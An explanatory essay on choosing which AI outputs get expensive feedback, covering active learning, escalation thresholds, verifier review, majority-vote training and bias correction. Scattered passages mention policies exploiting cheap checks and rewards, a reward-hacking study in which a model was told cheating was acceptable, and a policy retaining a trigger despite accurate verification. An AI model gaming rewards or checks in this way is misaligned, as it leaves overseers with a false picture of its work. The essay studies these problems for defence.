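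Another theory is that people forget their wrong answers while they wait for feedback, so these interfere less with learning the right ones. Smith and Kimball's results count against this theory, since delay hardly helped their students correct mistakes. In any case, a model's weights don't fade with time, so a policy that gives a wrong answer today is just as likely to give it next month unless an update changes the policy.

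An agent that reads feedback as text is more like a student, because its earlier mistakes can stay in its prompt. The ReLiveGym agents tended to keep their first strategy despite daily summaries of their results. Interference from earlier answers might be one reason, but the experiment did not test for it.

Motivation matters a great deal to students. Wisniewski and colleagues found that 21% of the effects of feedback on motivation were negative, and that most of these came from rewards or punishments that carried little information. A student can lose interest or ignore a comment, whereas a training algorithm applies the update regardless. What a model learns from a reward can still depend on the context, as it did when Anthropic's researchers told a model that cheating was acceptable. A student's response similarly depends on how they understand a comment, but the effect of context on a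 model doesn't involve effort or interest.

Delayed feedback also gives a person time to go back over a problem, and they may find the mistake before the teacher does. A policy does nothing between finishing an answer and receiving its grade, so it can check its work only while it is still writing. For this checking, which parts of the answer are graded matters more than how long the grade takes to arrive. A policy that makes a mistake and then corrects it earns the full reward if it receives a single grade at the end, but it can lose reward for the mistake if every step is graded.

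Two of the human findings have more plausible counterparts in models. The first is dependence on a guide. An ordinary reward can't guide the policy while it answers, because the policy receives it only afterward and never sees it in the prompt. But a coding agent that can run tests after every change gets constant feedback while it works, much like the archer. Training might teach it to keep making changes until the tests pass, without learning to reason about the code.

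Developers could check this by training some agents with tests always available and others with tests available half the time, then evaluating both without tests. They could also repeat the experiment many more times than researchers can with human volunteers. The motor-learning studies are too weak to predict the result, but their practice of testing people without the guide is worth copying.

The benefit of detailed feedback is the other finding that probably carries over from human learners to models. Swart and colleagues found that readers learned more from seeing the correct answer than from being told only whether they were right. R1-Zero's reward for a mathematics answer was equivalent to marking a student's work right or wrong, while training a model to imitate a correct solution is closer to showing the student the answer. Models can also learn more from detailed feedback, such as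 step labels or precise written notes.

The resemblance is limited. A student can read an explanation and apply the idea to a new problem, but standard reinforcement learning must first turn the explanation into numbers, which a policy can learn to exploit.

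## Which cases should get the expensive feedback?

A developer who can afford careful labels for only a fifth of a model's outputs has to decide how to use them. Active learning uses them for the cases that should teach the model most. Escalation starts with a cheap check of every case and sends the doubtful ones for careful labeling. Statistical correction uses a small sample of careful labels to measure the bias of the cheap labels, then subtracts it.

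### Choosing the most informative cases

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest kind of active learning, requests labels for the cases where the model's prediction is closest to 50/50. In an ideal case, this greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose an unknown pass mark lies between 0 and 100, and each label shows whether one score passes. Labeling a score of 50 halves the range that could contain the pass mark, and labeling the middle of what remains halves it again. After seven labels, less than 1% of the range is left. Choosing scores at random would take about 100 labels to get that close, because most of them fall far from the pass mark. According to MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, the error in such a case falls like 2⁻ⁿ with n actively chosen labels and like 1/n with n random ones.

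A single wrong label sends the search into the wrong half, so labeling errors undo much of this advantage. Gains in language models have been smaller. Mallen and Belrose gained two points from uncertainty sampling at one budget, and Lightman and colleagues found that labels on convincing wrong solutions were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions.

A prediction of 50% can have two causes. The model may not have learned which of two answers people prefer, or the answers may be equally good, in which case another label teaches it very little. Comparing several models helps to tell these apart. If one model gives the first answer a 95% chance of winning and another gives it 5%, a label will count heavily against one of them. If both give it 50%, a label favours neither. The expected information of a label measures this difference:

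expected information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and 0.29 bits for a prediction of 95% or 5%. The average prediction is 50% in both examples, but the label is worth 0.71 bits in the first and nothing in the second. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving in online RLHF relied partly on a similar measure of disagreement.

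*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) uses a simpler score to choose comparisons. If p is the predicted chance that the first item wins, a comparison scores p(1 − p), which is highest when the two items seem evenly matched. The method runs like a chess tournament, with new pairings after each round. In simulations with 100 items, it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the usual approach of fitting ratings to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

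That is a very favourable test. A hundred items form only 4,950 different pairs, so the random method must have repeated many of them. The simulated raters also followed nearly the same formula the method assumes, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos did not train a policy on the results. The tournament also has to wait for each round of answers.

### Confident mistakes

Uncertainty sampling skips cases where a model is confidently wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 95%, that case goes near the bottom of the list of cases to label, so nobody labels it and the mistake stays in the training data.

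Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, looked for such cases with the help of other models. They were building training data to reflect the preferences of many different people. A small model, Qwen3-4B, predicted which of two answers each person would prefer, and true labels replaced 20% of its predictions. Three larger models helped to choose which 20%. If the small model gives the first answer a probability of p, and the larger models give it m on average, then the expected squared error of the small model's prediction is:

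expected error = m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

Suppose the small model gives the first answer a probability of 95% and the larger models all give it 20%. Based on the larger models' probabilities, the small model's expected squared error is 0.72. For a comparison where the small model gives 50%, it is 0.25 whatever the larger models predict. Uncertainty sampling would still choose the 50% case. A rule based on disagreement among the larger models would also miss the small model's confident mistake, because the larger models all give the same probability.

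The table averages the results over four collections of simulated people. The first column of figures, calculated from the reported scores, shows the proportion by which the 20% of labels reduced the small model's total error. The second shows the accuracy score, out of 100, for the tenth of people whose preferences the data represented worst.

| How the 20% were chosen | Error removed | Score for the worst-served tenth |
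|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 0% | 77.5 |
| At random | 20% | 82.0 |
| Small model's uncertainty | 27% | 82.2 |
| Disagreement among larger models | 30% | 83.6 |
| Expected error | 46% | 87.4 |
| With all true labels known in advance | 82% | 94.3 |

Uncertainty sampling hardly helped the worst-served people more than random choice did, probably because many of the errors about them were confident ones.

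Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the data, in a version that gave extra weight to one group and to poorly served people. Using expected error to choose which cases got true labels closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone, while uncertainty sampling closed 40% to 49%. Thirteen people also ranked the policies' answers on 96 prompts. The policy with 20% true labels had about the same average rank as the one with all true labels (2.30 and 2.31), although the latter came first more often.

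The preferences in these collections were synthetic, and a developer with access to the larger models could use their predictions as the cheap labels. The method also can't find mistakes that the larger models share. If they too assign 95% probability to the wrong answer, the expected error is only 0.05. Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent votes suggests that such shared mistakes are common.

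A label's usefulness also depends on whom the developer wants to serve. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the people, more than a third of the budget went to that group. The group's score rose by 9 to 10 points, and the average score for everyone fell.

### Passing on only the doubtful cases

Active learning chooses among cases before training on them, while an escalation policy decides whether each output needs a careful check as it arrives. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) studied policies in which a cheap check gives each answer a score, w, between 0 and 1. The policy then accepts the answer, rejects it, or requests a careful check and follows the result.

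Suppose first that the scores are calibrated, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy then needs only two thresholds. If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as the cost of A careful checks, and a wrong rejection as much as the cost of R, their result gives:

accept if w > 1 − 1/A

reject if w < 1/R

If accepting a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as a careful check (A = 20) and rejecting a right one costs 5 times as much (R = 5), the policy accepts answers that the cheap check gives more than a 0.95 probability of being right, rejects those below 0.20, and pays for a careful check on the rest. If both kinds of mistake cost less than two careful checks, careful checking is never worth the money. Calibration alone doesn't make a cheap check useful. If half of all answers are right, a check that gives every answer 0.5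 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

Real scores are seldom calibrated, so the team's algorithm adjusts the thresholds as it goes. The developer sets a target, such as letting through 5% of wrong answers unchecked. Whenever a careful check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the answer scored above it and lowers it slightly if the answer scored below. With a 5% target, the upward move is 19 times as large as the downward one, so the threshold settles where about 5% of wrong answers score above it. The algorithm adjusts the rejection threshold by the same logic, using right answers.

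The algorithm also sends a random share of the confident cases to the careful check and gives those results extra weight. Without these checks, it would miss every wrong answer above the acceptance threshold and would never raise the threshold.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the share of wrong answers accepted unchecked stays below the target plus some slack. If the careful check has to cover a share q of the confident cases, and N wrong answers have arrived so far, the largest part of the slack is usually:

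√(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq))

Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With q at 10% and δ at 5%, this comes to 9 percentage points after 10,000 wrong answers and about 1 point after a million. The guarantee is therefore loose for small runs, but error rates in the experiments settled close to their targets.

The proof holds wherever the answers come from, even if a policy learns to exploit the fast check. If many wrong answers began to get top scores, the threshold should rise until most answers went to the careful check. The developer would still be protected on average but would lose the saving.

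A 5% target can also sound safer than it is, because it refers to the share of wrong answers that are accepted. If 900 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 45 of them are accepted, along with at most 100 right ones, so at least 31% of the accepted answers are wrong.

In one experiment, a language model filled in small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. The table shows the results when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections had the same target.

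| Checking method | Puzzles solved | Careful checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Escalation, 20% target | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Escalation, 5% target | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Escalation, 1% target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Careful check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The 1% target reduced accuracy by about a point and the number of careful checks by 46%. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the fast scores were less decisive. There, 60% of problems were solved with 2 careful checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. These experiments used the verdicts only to accept or reject answers, not to train a policy.

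### A second look at rejected answers

Escalation can be simpler when a fast check errs mostly in one direction. Rule checkers for mathematics seldom accept wrong answers but often reject right ones, so a developer can trust the acceptances and review only the rejections. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two large language models recheck 226,000 answers that a popular rule checker had rejected. The models agreed that 38.5% were right. The checker had usually rejected these because they contained words, were formatted differently, or used different notation for the same result.

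Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do this review during reinforcement learning. The problem it addresses is largest early in training, when the rule checker found no right answer for half of the questions, while the larger models found none for only 35%. GRPO gives the model no training signal on a question when none of its answers are marked right, so relying on the rule checker wasted about 15% of the questions.

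Adding TinyV raised the average score on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and made each training step take 6% longer. But nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from a test the team built from questions with hard-to-grade answers, where its accuracy rose by 10 points. On the other three tests, it gained an average of 0.2 points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 1.6. TinyV would probably help less on an ordinary dataset, because the training questions were ones on which the rule checker had made mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar combination of rules and a model, which raised scores by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

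Reviewing only the rejected answers can add false positives but can't remove any, because the reviewer can only turn rejections into acceptances. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers to hard questions are right and the rule checker misses five of them. If the reviewer wrongly approves 2% of the 950 wrong answers, it adds 19 false positives and recovers at most five right answers. Since the reviewer is a language model, some of those false positives may be exploitable too. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

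### Outside checks on a model that grades itself

Some training runs have no answer key. In majority-vote training, the policy writes a group of answers to each question, and the most common final answer serves as the key. At first, this works better than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were right, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because the wrong answers were so varied that few matched a wrong majority.

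Training then makes the majority answer more common, and more of the wrong answers match it. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

A limited amount of outside checking can prevent this. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that tests the majority answer with a formal proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Across nine tests it scored 35.4%, compared with 35.6% for training on true answers. Another method gives extra weight to votes that a software tool supports. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool approved were right, but the method beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse, so a check this unreliable should influence the vote without deciding it.

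In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtained true answers for 20% of the questions and used majority votes for the rest. Choosing the 20% at random did not prevent collapse, nor did choosing the questions with the most divided votes or the least probable answers.

They argue that a true answer is most useful where it changes the update most. To measure the change, they calculate the GRPO advantages twice, once with the majority answer treated as correct and once with the true answer, and take the distance between the two sets. The table shows this distance for groups of eight answers.

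| Votes | True answer | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for A, 3 for B | A | 0 |
| 5 for A, 3 for B | B | 5.7 |
| 7 for A, 1 for B | B | 5.7 |
| 7 for A, 1 for B | Neither | 2.8 |

A wrong seven-to-one majority does as much damage as a wrong five-to-three majority, because both push the update in exactly the wrong direction. Uncertainty sampling selects the five-to-three vote for careful feedback, even though that majority may well be right, in which case the feedback changes nothing.

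The distance depends on the true answer, so nobody can calculate it before obtaining the label. Wang and colleagues therefore trained two small classifiers to predict the distance from the votes, the lengths of the answers and the policy's internal activations. Their method, CARE, keeps the majority answers that look most reliable, obtains true answers for the questions with the largest predicted distance, and drops the remaining questions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3.

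| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true, most divided votes | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% true, largest actual distance | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% true, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE can only estimate the distance, yet it did better than choosing by the actual distance. This is probably because CARE drops doubtful questions, while the other methods keep training on every remaining majority vote, right or wrong. When Wang and colleagues dropped all the questions without true answers, the other methods improved too. Part of the advantage of targeted over random labels therefore comes from discarding bad labels, which costs nothing.

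CARE may miss some wrong majorities, because its classifiers learn from expensive answers that it requests only for questions they have already marked as doubtful. If a wrong majority looks reliable, no expensive answer will correct the classifier. Sparse checks can also fail to stop a policy from exploiting errors. When Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty verifier with an accurate one, the policy mostly kept using its trigger.

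### Subtracting a measured bias

Sometimes a developer doesn't need to find the individual mistakes, only to stop them from distorting the total. Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 of a model's answers and marks 70% of them as good. Experts label a random 200 of the same answers, and their approval rate is 6 points lower than the judge's on those 200. The corrected estimate is 64%:

corrected average = average cheap label + average of (careful label − cheap label) on the doubly labelled cases

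The judge's bias cancels because, on average, the first term equals the true rate plus the bias, and the second equals minus the bias. This works however biased the judge is, provided the experts are right and their 200 cases are a random sample.

The correction has a standard error of its own. If s_c² is the variance of the cheap labels, s_d² is the variance of the differences, and the two samples are treated as independent, then:

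standard error = √(s_c²/10,000 + s_d²/200)

Suppose the judge approves but the experts reject 10% of all answers, and the judge rejects but the experts approve another 4%. They then disagree on 14% of cases, s_d² is 0.136, and the standard error is 2.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 59% to 69%. Without the correction, the interval would be 69% to 71%, which is much narrower but excludes the corrected estimate.

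The 200 expert labels alone would have given a standard error of 3.4 points. The table shows how the value of the cheap labels depends on how often they disagree with the experts, with the average gap fixed at 6 points.

| Cases where judge and experts disagree | Standard error | Expert labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.7 points | 760 |
| 14% | 2.7 points | 328 |
| 30% | 3.9 points | 153 |

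At 30% disagreement, adding the 10,000 cheap labels makes the estimate worse than using the 200 expert labels alone. Giving the cheap labels less weight in the formula avoids this, but they still barely help at that level of disagreement. At 14% disagreement, even buying an unlimited number of cheap labels would lower the standard error by less than a tenth of a point, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 differences between cheap and expert labels.

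Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the DPO loss, which measures how badly a policy fits the preference labels. Their debiased version calculates the loss on all the AI labels. Then, for the comparisons that have both AI and human labels, it subtracts the loss with AI labels and adds the loss with human labels. People may have judged answers from another model, so each of those comparisons gets more weight if its answers are typical of the AI-labelled data and less if they aren't.

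If AI and human labels disagree on a share ν of comparisons, Xia and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most proportional to:

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of human labels, and v measures how complex the set of possible policies is. The human labels enter the bound through ν/n, where ν is the share of comparisons on which the two sources disagree. Each human label therefore counts as ten if they disagree on 10% of comparisons, and as 2.5 if they disagree on 40%. The bound doesn't give the constants, so a developer can't use it to work out how many labels to buy.

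A second method, based on identity preference optimization, estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to a reference model's. Unlike DPO, it doesn't assume that a hidden score for each answer determines people's choices. In large samples it makes the best possible use of the human labels, but the proof requires the judge's preferences to approach people's as the data grow, so the result applies better to a good judge than to a badly biased one.

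Both methods also need human labels on the kinds of answers the policy gives, and those answers change during training. If one answer in a thousand contains a trigger, a sample of 200 careful labels has only an 18% chance of including at least one. If the sample includes none, the correction can't subtract the bias that the trigger causes.

The experiments barely test the main promise. Xia and colleagues imitated a biased judge by flipping 40% of the preference labels at random, but this produces random errors rather than systematic ones. They then restored the true labels for a fifth of the data. On a task of writing positive film reviews, the corrected policy beat the starting model in 93% of comparisons, compared with 84% for a policy trained on the mixed labels without correction and 96% for one trained on all true labels. They didn't report a policy trained on the clean fifth alone in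 this comparison. By the exchange rate for random flips, a label with a 40% error rate carries one twenty-fifth as much information as a clean one, so the clean fifth held most of the information.

### Why some of the checks should be random

Each of these methods depends on something the developer has to know or guess in advance. Active learning requires a guess about where the cheap labels are wrong, from a source that doesn't share their mistakes. Escalation requires a score that tends to be higher for right answers, and a judgment of how serious each kind of mistake is. Correction requires careful labels on cases that had a known chance of being selected. Carefully labeling a random sample is the most direct way to test the guess about the cheap labels and check the score, and it also provides the labels that correction requires.

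Labels chosen to train a model can be misleading when they are also used to evaluate it. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, simulated a laboratory that measures 96 protein variants at a time and uses the results both to train a predictor and to judge it. They compared the predictor's score on these measurements with its score on a sealed test set. When the laboratory chose variants at random, the two scores differed by 0.03 on average. When it used a rule that favoured promising and varied proteins, the score on its measurements was 0.18 lower than the test score. A developer who relied on the lower score could reject a useful change to the predictor.

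The best choice of variants to measure also depended on the goal. Zeng and Luo used a language model to adjust the predictor's settings, and compared choosing variants at random with using a rule that favours variants that might be very good. The rule found more of the best variants but made the predictor worse at ranking the full set of variants.

Having experts label only selected answers causes a similar problem for bias correction. Suppose the judge is uncertain about 20% of answers and overrates those by 22 points, but overrates the rest by only 2. The overall bias is 6 points, so a judge score of 70% should be corrected to 64%. If the experts label only the uncertain answers, the developer subtracts 22 points instead and gets 48%.

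A developer can still check uncertain cases more often, as long as every case has some known chance of selection. If experts label 100 of 2,000 uncertain answers and 100 of 8,000 confident ones, each label in the first group represents 20 answers and each in the second represents 80. With these weights, the estimate returns to 64% on average. But if the confident answers have no chance of selection, weighting can't account for the errors among them.

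The share of the budget spent on random checks doesn't have to be large to catch common faults. If 1% of the answers that a cheap check confidently accepts are wrong, randomly checking 299 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. If the fault affects only one answer in a thousand, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks, so a developer worried about rare triggers also needs to search for them deliberately.
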